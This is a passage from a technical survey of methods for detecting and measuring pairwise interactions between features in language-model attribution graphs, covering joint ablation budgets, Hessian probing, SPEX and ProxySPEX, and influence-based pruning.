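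Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same asymmetry for patching between two prompts. They recommend thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but note that the backup is usually imperfect. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the primary component still revealed the other 30%. The backup may do very little while the primary is active, so weak hierarchy with a low threshold is the better rule for such pairs.

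Standard circuit-finding methods have this problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds an OR gate, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, from two attention heads in a toy transformer. ACDC, which tries removing components one at a time, drops the first input because the second is enough, then keeps the second. HISP, a gradient-based method, finds neither input because both gradients are zero at the prompt.

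The obvious remedy is to screen in both directions. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for the connections between components in GPT-2. They labeled a connection AND if it mattered only when they broke a clean run, OR if it mattered only when they repaired a corrupted run, and additive if it mattered in both. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second connection made little further difference in the AND group. Removing one had little effect in the OR group, and removing two did clearly more damage than removing one in the additive group. The labels depend on the chosen cut-offs. If the search in one direction returns far more connections than the other, additive connections end up in the AND or OR group, so they kept the two lists about the same length.

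Screening dictionary features in both directions takes two gradients, one with every feature on and one with every feature off. The gradient with every feature off can miss some pairs. If features 1 and 2 form an OR gate that works only when feature 3 is on, restoring either of them alone does nothing. One solution is to start from a corrupted prompt that shares most of its features with the original. Another is to compute gradients at about ten points between all features off and all features on, which takes about 0.3 seconds, and score each feature by its largest absolute gradient. Averaging the gradients, as Integrated Gradients does, would miss exclusive-or pairs because their gradients run from +1 to −1 and cancel.

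None of this helps if real interactions don't follow the rule. Butler and colleagues measure how often they do, using random joint ablations.

### Pairs that meet somewhere in the model

Two features can interact only if some nonlinear part of the model responds to both. An attribution graph already shows which features feed into which targets, so researchers can use it to select candidate pairs without running the model again. Taking the ten strongest edges into each of 3,000 target features gives 45 pairs per target, or at most 135,000 pairs in total. Jointly ablating every pair would take at most 22.5 minutes at 100 pairs per second.

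The edge weights can narrow this down further. Suppose a target has pre-activation $h$, activation function $f$, and edges of weight $c_i$ and $c_j$ from two sources. The interaction that arises at this target is

$$f(h) - f(h-c_i) - f(h-c_j) + f(h-c_i-c_j).$$

For the earlier JumpReLU, with a threshold of 4 and $h = 6$, two edges of weight 3 again give an interaction of 6. Two edges of weight 1.5 give $6 - 4.5 - 4.5 + 0 = -3$, because either source alone keeps the target on. Two edges of weight 0.5 give 0, because the target stays on even with both sources removed. Multiplying each result by the target's effect on the metric gives a score for ranking the pairs without any ablations.

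The same arithmetic works for inactive targets, including the default feature that two others suppress, which the gradient difference missed. For that feature, $h = 1 - 2 - 2 = -3$ and both edges have weight −2, so the formula gives $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$. The default feature lowers the metric, so the interaction on the metric is −1, which is correct. However, nearly all of a dictionary's features are inactive at any given token, so a researcher would need some idea of which ones to include.

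This screen covers one target at a time, with the target's other inputs fixed. It therefore misses pairs whose influence reaches a common target only through intermediate features, and pairs that act through attention patterns or normalisation, which the graph holds constant. For attention, a researcher can rank the QK attributions instead.

Restricting the search to pairs of features at the same token position is cruder. With 3,000 features spread evenly over 13 tokens, it keeps about 350,000 pairs, or 8% of the total, which take almost an hour to ablate. It also drops important pairs, such as the features for the two final digits in 36+59, which start out on different tokens.

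The functions of two features may also indicate how they interact. In the circuit for the sentences about John and Mary, Chen and colleagues found that AND gates typically combine components with different functions, while the inputs to an OR gate almost always have the same function. This finding comes from one task in one small model, but it makes sense, because two features with the same function are natural candidates for redundancy even if neither has a large effect alone.

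### Pairs that are often active together

All the features in an attribution graph are active on the prompt, so a co-activation screen has to use other texts. A researcher runs the model on a large corpus, counts how often each pair is active on the same token, and keeps the most frequent pairs. The researcher can reuse the counts for every later prompt.

The best evidence on screening pairs by how often their features are active together comes from *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), and it is discouraging. *PolySAE* adds terms to a sparse autoencoder's decoder for products of two or three features. For instance, the product of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can contribute a direction for Starbucks that neither feature has alone. The length of a pair's vector measures how strongly the dictionary has learned to combine the two features. On a million texts with GPT-2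 Small, this strength had a correlation of just 0.06 with how often the two features were active together.

Koromilas and colleagues contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Covariance is itself largely a measure of co-occurrence, so a high correlation is expected there, and the 0.06 is more informative. If the 0.06 also holds for the interactions that ablation measures, then ranking pairs by frequency is hardly better than choosing them at random.

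Whether it carries over is unclear, because the learned strengths describe how to reconstruct one layer's activations, not how the features affect an output. Koromilas and colleagues also tested steering, which moved the intended word up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases. But they steered by adding the two features' ordinary directions, so the test left out the pair terms.

Their results give a rough idea of how many pairs might matter. Among the 10,000 most active features, 292,361 of about 50 million pairs (0.6%) had a non-negligible strength. The same share of 4.5 million pairs would be about 26,000, which would take less than five minutes to ablate. Frequency would be a bad way to find these pairs. It is biased against rare combinations, which may be what makes a prompt worth explaining.

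### Random probes of the Hessian

Hessian-vector products can show which features interact strongly with at least one other feature, but using a vector $v$ of all ones can miss some of them. The product then gives each feature the sum of its row in the Hessian, where interactions of opposite sign cancel. For $F = m_1m_2 - m_2m_3$, feature 2 has an interaction of +1 with feature 1 and −1 with feature 3, so its row sum is 0, although it is the only feature that interacts with two others.

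Choosing each entry of $v$ to be +1 or −1 by a coin flip avoids this. Entry $i$ of the product is $\sum_j H_{ij}v_j$, and its square is

$$(Hv)_i^2 = \sum_j\sum_k H_{ij}H_{ik}\,v_jv_k.$$

If $j$ and $k$ are different, $v_jv_k$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and averages to 0. If they are the same, $v_jv_k$ is always 1. Only the squared entries survive:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Hv)_i^2\big] = \sum_j H_{ij}^2.$$

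In the example, the product for feature 2 is 0 half the time and ±2 the other half. Its square averages to 2, which is $1^2 + (-1)^2$.

The same kind of expansion gives the error. Writing $S_i$ for the sum of squares in row $i$, the variance from a single probe is

$$2\Big(S_i^2 - \sum_j H_{ij}^4\Big) \le 2S_i^2.$$

The average over $K$ probes therefore has a relative standard error of at most $\sqrt{2/K}$. This bound is 25% for 32 probes, and halving it takes 128 probes. A row with one non-zero entry has no error, since flipping the sign of its only term doesn't change the square.

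The sum includes the feature's own second derivative, $H_{ii}$, which isn't an interaction. A small change takes it out. Multiplying the result by the feature's own sign gives

$$v_i(Hv)_i = H_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i} v_iv_j\,H_{ij}.$$

Across probes, the average of this quantity estimates $H_{ii}$, and its variance estimates the sum of squared interactions alone.

A pair with a Hessian entry of size $t$ adds $t^2$ to the row totals of both its features, so the totals include the interaction even when entries have opposite signs or a feature has little effect on its own. The researcher flags the features with the largest totals, allowing a margin for the 25% error, and computes one ordinary Hessian column for each. For 300 flagged features, this takes 332 products in total, or 20 to 30 seconds at the speeds measured for JAX.

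However, a large total doesn't guarantee a large individual interaction. The squares of one entry of 0.3 and of 900 entries of 0.01 both sum to 0.09, and a freely varying normalisation denominator might produce the second pattern. All the probes must also differentiate the same function, so a researcher can't clamp the downstream member of each pair at this stage. Pairs along a simple chain will therefore look like interactions until the joint ablation distinguishes them. Finally, if a threshold leaves the Hessian at zero, the probes will also return zero.

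### Recovering the partners from few products

A form of group testing can also find the partners without computing a column for each flagged feature. In the simplest case, every feature has at most one partner and the diagonal is zero. Each of the 3,000 features is given a 12-digit binary number. Each digit requires one product with a vector that is 1 for the features with a 1 in that place and 0 for the rest. If a feature's only partner is number 5 (binary 101) and their interaction is 0.7, the feature's entry is 0.7 in the products for the first and third digits from the right, and 0 in the others. One more product, with a vector of all ones, gives the size of the interaction, so thirteen products identify every partner. The method fails when a feature has more than one partner, because the products add their contributions together.

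Compressed sensing handles features with several partners. Park and Nakatsukasa (2023), in *Approximating Sparse Matrices and their Functions using Matrix-vector products*, recover a matrix with at most $k$ sizeable entries per row from its products with random vectors. For each row, their method starts with a guess, then repeatedly adjusts it to fit that row's measurements and sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. All the rows share the same products. The recommended number of products is $2k\log(n/k)$, or 115 for ten partners among 3,000 features, though they report that about $10k$, here 100, work well in practice. Computing 115 products would take 7 to 10 seconds in JAX, compared with 3 to 4.5 minutes for all 3,000 columns.

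The recovered matrix can be checked by multiplying it by the random vectors and comparing the results with the measured products. Park and Nakatsukasa suggest about five extra vectors for an independent test. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, and rows with many more than $k$ partners come out wrong. This may be less serious for a Hessian, because it is symmetric. A hub feature that interacts with hundreds of others has a dense row, but each of those interactions also appears in the partner's row, which may be sparse enough to recover.

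If another screen has already supplied a list of candidate pairs, even fewer products may be enough. Two features with no candidate partners in common can share a product, since their contributions land in different entries. *Nearly Instance Optimal Sparse Matrix Approximation from Matrix-Vector Products* (Musco and Ramesh, 2026) bounds the number of products needed using the degeneracy of the candidate pattern. The degeneracy is the smallest $k$ for which repeatedly deleting every row and column with at most $k$ remaining candidate entries eventually deletes everything. If all other entries are zero, twice the degeneracy is enough to recover the matrix exactly, and no method can use fewer products than the degeneracy. A pattern with at most 10 candidates per feature has a degeneracy of at most 10 and needs at most 20 products. Adding a hub that pairs with everything raises the degeneracy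 by only one. Half of the products are with the transpose of the matrix, and a Hessian is its own transpose, so about ten should be enough.

In a real model, the entries outside the candidate list won't be exactly zero. *Fixed-sparsity matrix approximation from matrix-vector products* (Amsel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that with $s$ candidates per row, a number of products proportional to $s/\varepsilon$ brings the total error within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The best possible error is the combined size (root sum of squares) of all the entries outside the list, which can be large. If a row has ten candidates and 2,990 other entries of 0.01, the other entries have a combined size of about 0.55. With 100 random products, they would add noise of about 0.06 to each candidate's estimate, enough to hide a small interaction.

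These methods save little time on a single prompt with 3,000 features, because computing the full Hessian takes only minutes. They are more useful for long prompts or hundreds of prompts. They also can't find interactions that the Hessian leaves out. *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data* (2016) avoids that limitation because it searches a table of data instead of a matrix of derivatives. It uses random projections and sorting to find strong interactions without checking every pair, and a researcher could in principle apply it to the results of random ablations.

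### Hessian detection in image classifiers

*H-Sets* uses the Hessian to find interactions and a different method to score them. Its features are pixels. It starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region of the image, computes that pixel's column of the Hessian, and adds every pixel whose entry exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. If the set is still too small, it repeats the process from the new pixels, up to 2,000 pixels per set on ImageNet. It builds five sets per image and scores each by averaging gradients along a path for random subsets of its pixels.

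Two of these choices would be mistakes for dictionary features. Keeping only entries above a positive threshold discards every negative interaction, including those between redundant features, whereas thresholding absolute values would keep the strong ones. The scoring stage also fails to isolate interactions. Its description refers to Harsanyi dividends, but the published formula sums non-negative subset scores without a dividend's alternating signs. For two independent features, $F = m_1 + m_2$, every subset gets a positive score even though the features don't interact. Ablating the candidates jointly would avoid this problem.

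The main test deletes the pixels a method ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's performance falls, so a higher number is better. The table also includes a version of *H-Sets* with random starting pixels and two methods that score pixels one at a time, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift.

| Network (ImageNet) | *H-Sets* | Random start | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
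| VGG | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| ResNet | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

*H-Sets* beats all five methods in its main comparison on every network, both on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird photographs. But DeepLift, which appears only in the supplement, does better on two of the four ImageNet networks without using interactions. The results also depend a good deal on the starting pixel, which is chosen using first-order scores. By contrast, the MobileNet result stays between 0.37 and 0.41 as the Hessian threshold varies from 0.1 to 0.8. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the Hessian entries contribute little. Replacing the chosen partners with random pixels from the same region would help distinguish these explanations. *H-Sets* takes 16 to 46 seconds per image,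 compared with less than 0.3 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

*H-Sets* supports separating screening from scoring, but it is weak evidence that using Hessian entries to choose pairs finds the right ones. It doesn't compare its candidates with the pairs that exhaustive joint ablation would find.

### A budget for 3,000 features

No single screen finds every kind of pair, but most screens are quick enough that a researcher can run several and ablate every pair that any of them selects. The single ablations in the budget below are necessary anyway, so recording a gradient after each one adds only a minute.

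| Step | Time | Pairs selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each feature and take the gradient | 90 seconds | The 20,000 largest gradient differences |
| Take gradients at ten points from all off to all on | 0.3 seconds | 4,950, from 100 features that matter there but not at the prompt |
| Apply the threshold formula to the graph's edges | Seconds | The 10,000 largest results |
| Draw pairs at random from the rest | None | 5,000 |
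| Jointly ablate all 39,950 selected pairs | 400 seconds | |

The whole procedure takes a little over eight minutes per prompt, about 90 times faster than ablating every pair. A hundred prompts would take about 14 hours instead of 52 days. Clamping the downstream feature in each pair doubles the number of joint ablations and raises the time to about 15 minutes per prompt. Replacing the first step's gradients with random probes and 300 Hessian columns would save at most 40 seconds and would miss effects that appear only when an actual ablation crosses a threshold.

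The researcher uses the 5,000 random pairs to estimate how many large interactions the screens missed. If none of these pairs has a large interaction, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 5,000 of the unselected pairs do. There are 4.46 million unselected pairs, so as many as 2,700 large interactions could still be missing. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 134,000 random pairs and another 22 minutes.

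## Estimating interactions from random joint ablations

Ablating a single pair gives information about that pair only. If a run instead ablates a random half of the 3,000 active features, the result depends a little on every pair. With enough of these runs, a researcher can fit a function that predicts the metric from the mask, then get the interactions from it. The method needs no derivatives, so thresholds and jumps aren't a problem.

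### Regression on pair terms

The most direct version uses least squares to fit

$$\hat F(m) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i m_i + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,m_i m_j.$$

If each feature is on half the time, $\beta_{ij}$ estimates the Banzhaf interaction index, the pair's interaction averaged over random backgrounds.

This works well for a small number of features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) applied 384 random masks to the 16 most active sparse autoencoder features at one layer and token position, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. It fitted 137 coefficients (one constant, 16 single features and 120 pairs) on 256 of the masks and predicted the effects of the other 128. Across six tasks on each of three models, single-feature effects alone explained 92% to 98.5% of the variance for the median prompt. Adding pairs improved the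 ranking of unseen masks in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with 120 random three-way terms made the rankings worse in every setting.

Pairwise interactions may matter more in an attribution graph because it includes features from early layers. When Mistral-7B recalled facts, the effects of individual features left 27% of the variance unexplained at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24. Ma and colleagues found a similar trend when they replaced the learned features with random directions, so part of the decline comes from having fewer layers left to run.

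The regression needs more masks than coefficients. With 160 masks for the 137 coefficients, pair terms improved the ranking in only nine of the 18 settings. With 224 masks, they improved it in all 18. For 3,000 features there are 4,501,501 coefficients, the same as the number of runs in an exhaustive test (one with everything on, 3,000 single ablations and 4,498,500 pairs). At the ratio of 224 masks to 137 coefficients, the regression would need 7.4 million runs, or about 20 hours at 100 runs a second. Exhaustive joint ablation would take 12.5 hours at the same speed and has no fitting error.

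A penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, as in the lasso, reduces the number of masks needed. But the regression still has to include a term for every pair, and for every triple if the model includes three-way interactions. In the tests reported in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), second-order regression was feasible only up to 63 inputs.

### SPEX: finding large coefficients by decoding

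SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids listing the pairs by searching for the largest Fourier coefficients of the metric. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each involves only a few features. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average interaction. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients to Harsanyi dividends because small measurement errors stay small in the Fourier transform, whereas dividends can amplify them.

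The method has five steps.

1. Give each feature a random code of $b$ bits, usually eight. For each of the $2^b$ possible bit patterns, build a mask that turns on the features whose codes share an odd number of 1s with the pattern.
2. Run the model on these masks and take the Fourier transform of the results. This gives $2^b$ totals, called bins. The codes of a set's members, added bit by bit without carrying, give the label of the bin that contains the set's coefficient.
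3. Repeat the runs with chosen groups of features flipped from on to off or off to on. A flip reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features.
4. For each bin, use the pattern of sign changes to work out which set of features it contains.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far from every bin that contains them, and try the remaining bins again. Three independent assignments of codes help separate coefficients that share a bin.

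For example, let $F = m_1m_2$, and give features 1, 2 and 3 the codes 01, 10 and 11. The four masks turn on no features, features 1 and 3, features 2 and 3, and features 1 and 2. Only the last gives a metric of 1. After the transform, bin 11 contains 1/4. This could be the coefficient for features 1 and 2 together, since 01 and 10 add to 11, or for feature 3 alone. Flipping feature 1 in all four masks changes the bin to −1/4, while flipping feature 3 leaves it at 1/4, so the coefficient is for features 1 and 2 together. Multiplying it by 4 gives an interaction of 1, as expected for an AND.

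Flipping every feature separately would take 3,000 repeats. SPEX chooses the groups with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs only about $5\log_2 n$ groups. This resembles using binary numbers to find a feature's only partner from a few Hessian-vector products, but the BCH code also tolerates errors. It can identify a set of features if the set's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can still identify a pair when three signs are wrong.

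The total is about $3 \times 2^b \times 5\log_2 n$ runs. Butler and colleagues give a total of about 20,000 for interactions of up to five among 100 inputs, although the main setting in *SPEX* uses 31,488. Either figure is a tiny fraction of an exhaustive search, since 100 inputs form 79 million sets of up to five inputs.

Kang and colleagues masked words in film reviews and measured faithfulness, the share of the metric's variance that the fitted function explains on 10,000 new random masks.

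| Words in review | SPEX | Best single-effect method | Pair regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | Not feasible |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | Not feasible |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | Not feasible |

SPEX therefore works on about 1,000 inputs, and somewhat more, but its advantage shrinks as the text gets longer. Its advantage is also smaller on some other tasks, such as answering questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, where SPEX scored 0.48 and the best single-effect method scored 0.44. SPEX found an average of 209 coefficients for reviews of 16 to 31 words, but 82 for the longest reviews. Long reviews probably don't contain fewer interactions, so SPEX may be missing many of the smaller ones.

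*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study that checks an interaction by changing the input. GPT-4o mini answered an altered version of the trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time, and SPEX found a strong interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words nearly eliminated the wrong answers. The scores for single words didn't reveal this joint effect, although it involves four inputs rather than a pair.

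### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the masks

ProxySPEX replaces the structured masks and the decoder with a general-purpose prediction model.

1. Draw masks at random, with each feature on half the time, and run the model on each one.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether feature 7 is on, and ends in a predicted value. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.
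3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. On a film-review task and an image-captioning task, about 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.
5. Optionally, re-estimate the chosen coefficients by regression on the original runs, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and works up from the leaves of each tree. Where a tree splits on feature $i$, let $L$ be the coefficient for some set of features in the "off" branch and $R$ the coefficient for the same set in the "on" branch. When the branches are combined, the coefficient for that set is $(L+R)/2$, and the coefficient for the set with $i$ added is $(L-R)/2$.

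A tree for the AND function splits on feature 1 and, if it is on, splits on feature 2. The split on feature 2 has leaves 0 and 1, which give a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for feature 2. The "off" branch of the first split contains only 0. Combining the branches gives a constant of 1/4, a coefficient of −1/4 for each feature, and a coefficient of $(0+1/2)/2 = 1/4$ for the pair, the same pair coefficient that SPEX finds.

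Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs. The overall speedup was smaller, about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for an image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. They tested it with $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ masks, where $\alpha$ was 2, 4, 6 or 8, on inputs with between 60 and 512 features. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso with only single effects, which stopped improving as they added masks.

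ProxySPEX measures the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) corrects for this by also estimating the interactions in the trees' prediction errors. The correction gets noisier as the number of features grows, so the paper recommends it for pairs only when there are fewer than 30 features or far more masks than features. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, also extracts interactions from deep trees much faster. Without the correction, it handles more than 1,000 features with lower error than ProxySPEX. However, the exact answers used to measure error on large tabular problems come from tree-based models, which a tree-based method should fit unusually well.

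### How often large interactions have large parts

A tree is built one question at a time, so it is likely to find an interaction only if one of the features improves the prediction by itself. Butler and colleagues measured how often real interactions meet this condition. They ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until it explained over 90% of the variance, then listed the largest coefficients. For each set of features on the list, they checked whether the subsets with exactly one feature removed were also on the list. On average, over 80% were.

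That figure overstates how often the direct subsets of interactions are on the list, because single features score 100% almost automatically. A single feature's only direct subset is the empty set, whose coefficient is the metric's overall average and is nearly always on the list. Butler and colleagues give an example in which the list contains the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. This list scores 7/8, although only one of the two features in its only pair is also listed on its own.

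Butler and colleagues also report two other measures. The first counts a set if it can be built up one feature at a time, in some order, with every intermediate set on the list. Nearly all sets met this condition. For a pair, it means that at least one member is on the list, which is weak hierarchy. The second measure, the strictest, counts a set only if all of its subsets are on the list, which for a pair is strong hierarchy. The score on this measure fell somewhat as the list grew longer, but Butler and colleagues still consider it strong support for a hierarchy.

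This doesn't justify choosing pairs by their single ablation effects, though, because Fourier coefficients average over backgrounds. The next table compares single ablation effects with Fourier coefficients for features that are both on at the prompt.

| Gate | Effect of ablating feature 1 | Coefficient for feature 1 | Coefficient for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
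| Exclusive or | +1 | 0 | −1/2 |

An OR pair satisfies the hierarchy in Fourier terms. Random masks can reveal redundant pairs that single ablations miss, because the backup is often already off when a mask removes the primary feature. Exclusive-or pairs are difficult for trees. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees perform poorly in a simulation with ten interactions of five features each and no smaller terms.

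### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating attention heads as the features. They measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions on US history from the MMLU benchmark and kept another 111 for testing. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups of 96 heads, and ran 5,000 random masks per group. Each mask took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, or roughly 2.5 hours per group.

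They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep. Because the function has few terms, they could search for the best set with integer programming instead of trying every combination. ProxySPEX's choices had higher test accuracy than the lasso's and the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size, in all three groups of layers and at all three pruning levels. In a later overview, Butler and colleagues add that pruning could raise accuracy above the full model's. With 111 test questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences may be noise.

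The heads in the early layers acted almost independently. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in later layers, and most of them were between heads in the same layer. The ablation method may contribute to this, because Butler and colleagues scaled up the combined output of a layer's remaining heads to compensate for the removed ones. Removing one head therefore changes the contribution of every other head in that layer. Suppose a layer has just two heads, each independently adding 1. With both on, the output is 2. With one removed, the other is doubled to 2, and with both removed, the output is 0. The interaction is $2-2-2+0=-2$, entirely because of the scaling. The effect is much weaker with 32 heads, and it applies to early layers too, so scaling alone doesn't explain the increase with depth.

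Measuring all 4,560 pairs among the 96 heads exactly would have taken 4,657 runs, including the single ablations and the intact model, which is fewer than the 5,000 runs used for random masks. Random masks were still a reasonable choice for pruning because they show what happens when many heads are missing.

### The cost for 3,000 features

For 3,000 features, $n\log_2 n$ is about 34,700, so multiplying by 2 to 8 gives between 69,000 and 277,000 masks.

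| Method | Model runs | Time at 100 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| SPEX, 8-bit codes | 46,848 | 8 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, $\alpha = 2$ | 69,000 | 12 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, $\alpha = 8$ | 277,000 | 46 minutes |
| SPEX, 12-bit codes | 749,568 | 2 hours |
| Joint ablation of every pair | 4,498,500 | 12.5 hours |

SPEX looks fastest with 8-bit codes, but these give only 256 bins. If every feature had its own sizeable coefficient, each bin would hold about 12 single-feature coefficients, and the decoder would struggle to separate them. With 12-bit codes, there would be 4,096 bins, more than the number of features.

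The ProxySPEX figures extrapolate well beyond 512 inputs, the largest size at which Butler and colleagues tested faithfulness. They also ran ProxySPEX on 50,000 training images, using 300,000 models that other researchers had trained on random halves of the data, so $\alpha$ was only about 0.38. The strongest interactions looked sensible, with near-duplicate images appearing as redundant, but Butler and colleagues report no faithfulness score for that study. The $n\log_2 n$ rule is a rough guide borrowed from compressed sensing, and it assumes that the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

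Noise also limits which interactions these masks can detect. If each of the 3,000 features adds 1 point to the metric, the metric has a standard deviation of about 27 points across random masks. An estimate of one pair's interaction from 69,000 masks then has a standard error of about $4 \times 27/\sqrt{69{,}000} = 0.4$ points. Among 4.5 million pairs, a few estimates will be more than five standard errors from zero by chance, so an interaction has to be about 2 points, twice the effect of a single feature, to be distinguishable from noise.

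Fitting the single effects first removes most of this noise. If they leave 5% of the variance unexplained, an interaction of about 0.5 points is detectable with 69,000 masks, and one of about 0.2 points is detectable with 277,000. Measuring smaller interactions would still require direct joint ablation.

No published work appears to apply SPEX or ProxySPEX to sparse autoencoder or transcoder features. The closest is the pair regression of Ma and colleagues, which covers 16 features at a time and doesn't need a sparse method. The output may also be hard to interpret. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to interpret SPEX's complex interactions between words and phrases, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation too. Pairs of labelled features should be easier to read than interactions among four or five words.

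### Masks close to the full state

The most serious objection to random masks is that removing half of the features puts the model in states it never normally reaches. Suppose an answer depends on ten features and disappears if any one of them is off. With no other features removed, each pair among the ten has an interaction of 1. In random masks, the other eight are all on only 1 time in 256, so the average interaction is 0.004, close to zero even though the mechanism is essential to the answer.

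A researcher can instead keep each feature with a higher probability $p$. The next table shows what this does with 3,000 features. The last column assumes that most of the variation comes from independent single effects.

| Probability of keeping a feature | Features removed on average | Average interaction in the ten-feature example | Masks needed, relative to $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.004 | 1 |
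| 0.75 | 750 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 0.43 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 0.92 | 25 |

The number of masks rises because few of them remove any particular pair. At $p = 0.99$, both members of a pair are off in only one mask in 10,000. Increasing the number of masks 25-fold, from 69,000 to about 1.7 million, takes almost five hours and loses most of the saving over exhaustive ablation. Keeping 90% of the features is probably a better compromise, at about 190,000 masks or half an hour.

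Other methods choose or weight masks differently. LIME, a widely used method for scoring single inputs, gives more weight to masks that remove little. The usual Shapley value estimator favours masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Thies and colleagues choose the number of kept features uniformly at random, so with 3,000 features only about 1% of their masks would remove 30 or fewer.

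These choices affect what the scores can predict. On the longest film reviews, the Shapley values that Kang and colleagues computed had a faithfulness of −17 on half-empty masks, far worse than predicting the same value every time. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are designed to divide up the output on the full input, not to make such predictions. Similarly, a high faithfulness score on half-empty masks doesn't guarantee good predictions near the prompt.

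Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that pair terms remain useful with milder masks, though smaller changes leave less variance for them to explain. When they kept 75% of the features instead of 50%, pair terms still improved the rankings in all nine settings. When they halved the features' contributions instead of removing them, single effects explained more of the variance in eight of the nine. They varied only 16 features and left everything else in place, so even masks that removed half of those 16 kept the model fairly close to its normal state.

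The same approach could work for an attribution graph, with random masks applied to a set of candidate features and the others kept on. With 100 candidates, ProxySPEX would need 1,300 to 5,300 masks, compared with 4,950 joint ablations to test every pair directly. With 1,000 candidates, it would need 20,000 to 80,000 masks instead of 499,500 joint ablations, but a half-empty mask would then remove 500 features. Masking therefore greatly reduces the number of runs only for large sets, where half-empty masks also change the prompt's activations most. ProxySPEX can fit its trees to masks that keep 90% of the features, although Butler and colleagues used only half-empty ones. SPEX would have to be redesigned to use such masks, because its transform needs each feature to be on about half the time.

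## Pruning features and pair terms from the graph

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, far too many to read, so researchers prune the graph before interpreting it. They usually do so without having measured any pairwise interactions, and can therefore remove features that matter mainly through their joint effects. Pair terms need pruning as well, but removing millions of individually negligible terms can discard a large total effect.

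### Pruning by influence

Ameisen and colleagues rank features by their influence on the output along all paths through the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total absolute weight entering the same target, so each target's inputs sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these shares, then $A^2$ holds the shares along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

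$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

A node's influence is its total share of each output logit, weighted by that logit's probability. The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of all influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable, and they describe them as arbitrary.

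For example, suppose the only output logit receives 3 units from feature C and −1 from feature D, and C receives 3 units from feature A and 2 from feature B.

| Node | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 43% |
| A | 0.75 × 3/5 = 0.45 | 69% |
| B | 0.75 × 2/5 = 0.30 | 86% |
| D | 1/4 = 0.25 | 100% |

The 80% threshold keeps C and A. But if C is a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 4, it fires only when A and B are both active, and the pruned graph leaves out B.

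Influence has an advantage over single ablations. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so a feature still gets credit if later heads would compensate for its removal. However, it gets no credit for keeping another feature inactive, because inactive features aren't in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence measure by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and recording how much the output changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did. Because each ablation removed only one feature, the test doesn't cover features that matter only together.

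### Pruning before pairing

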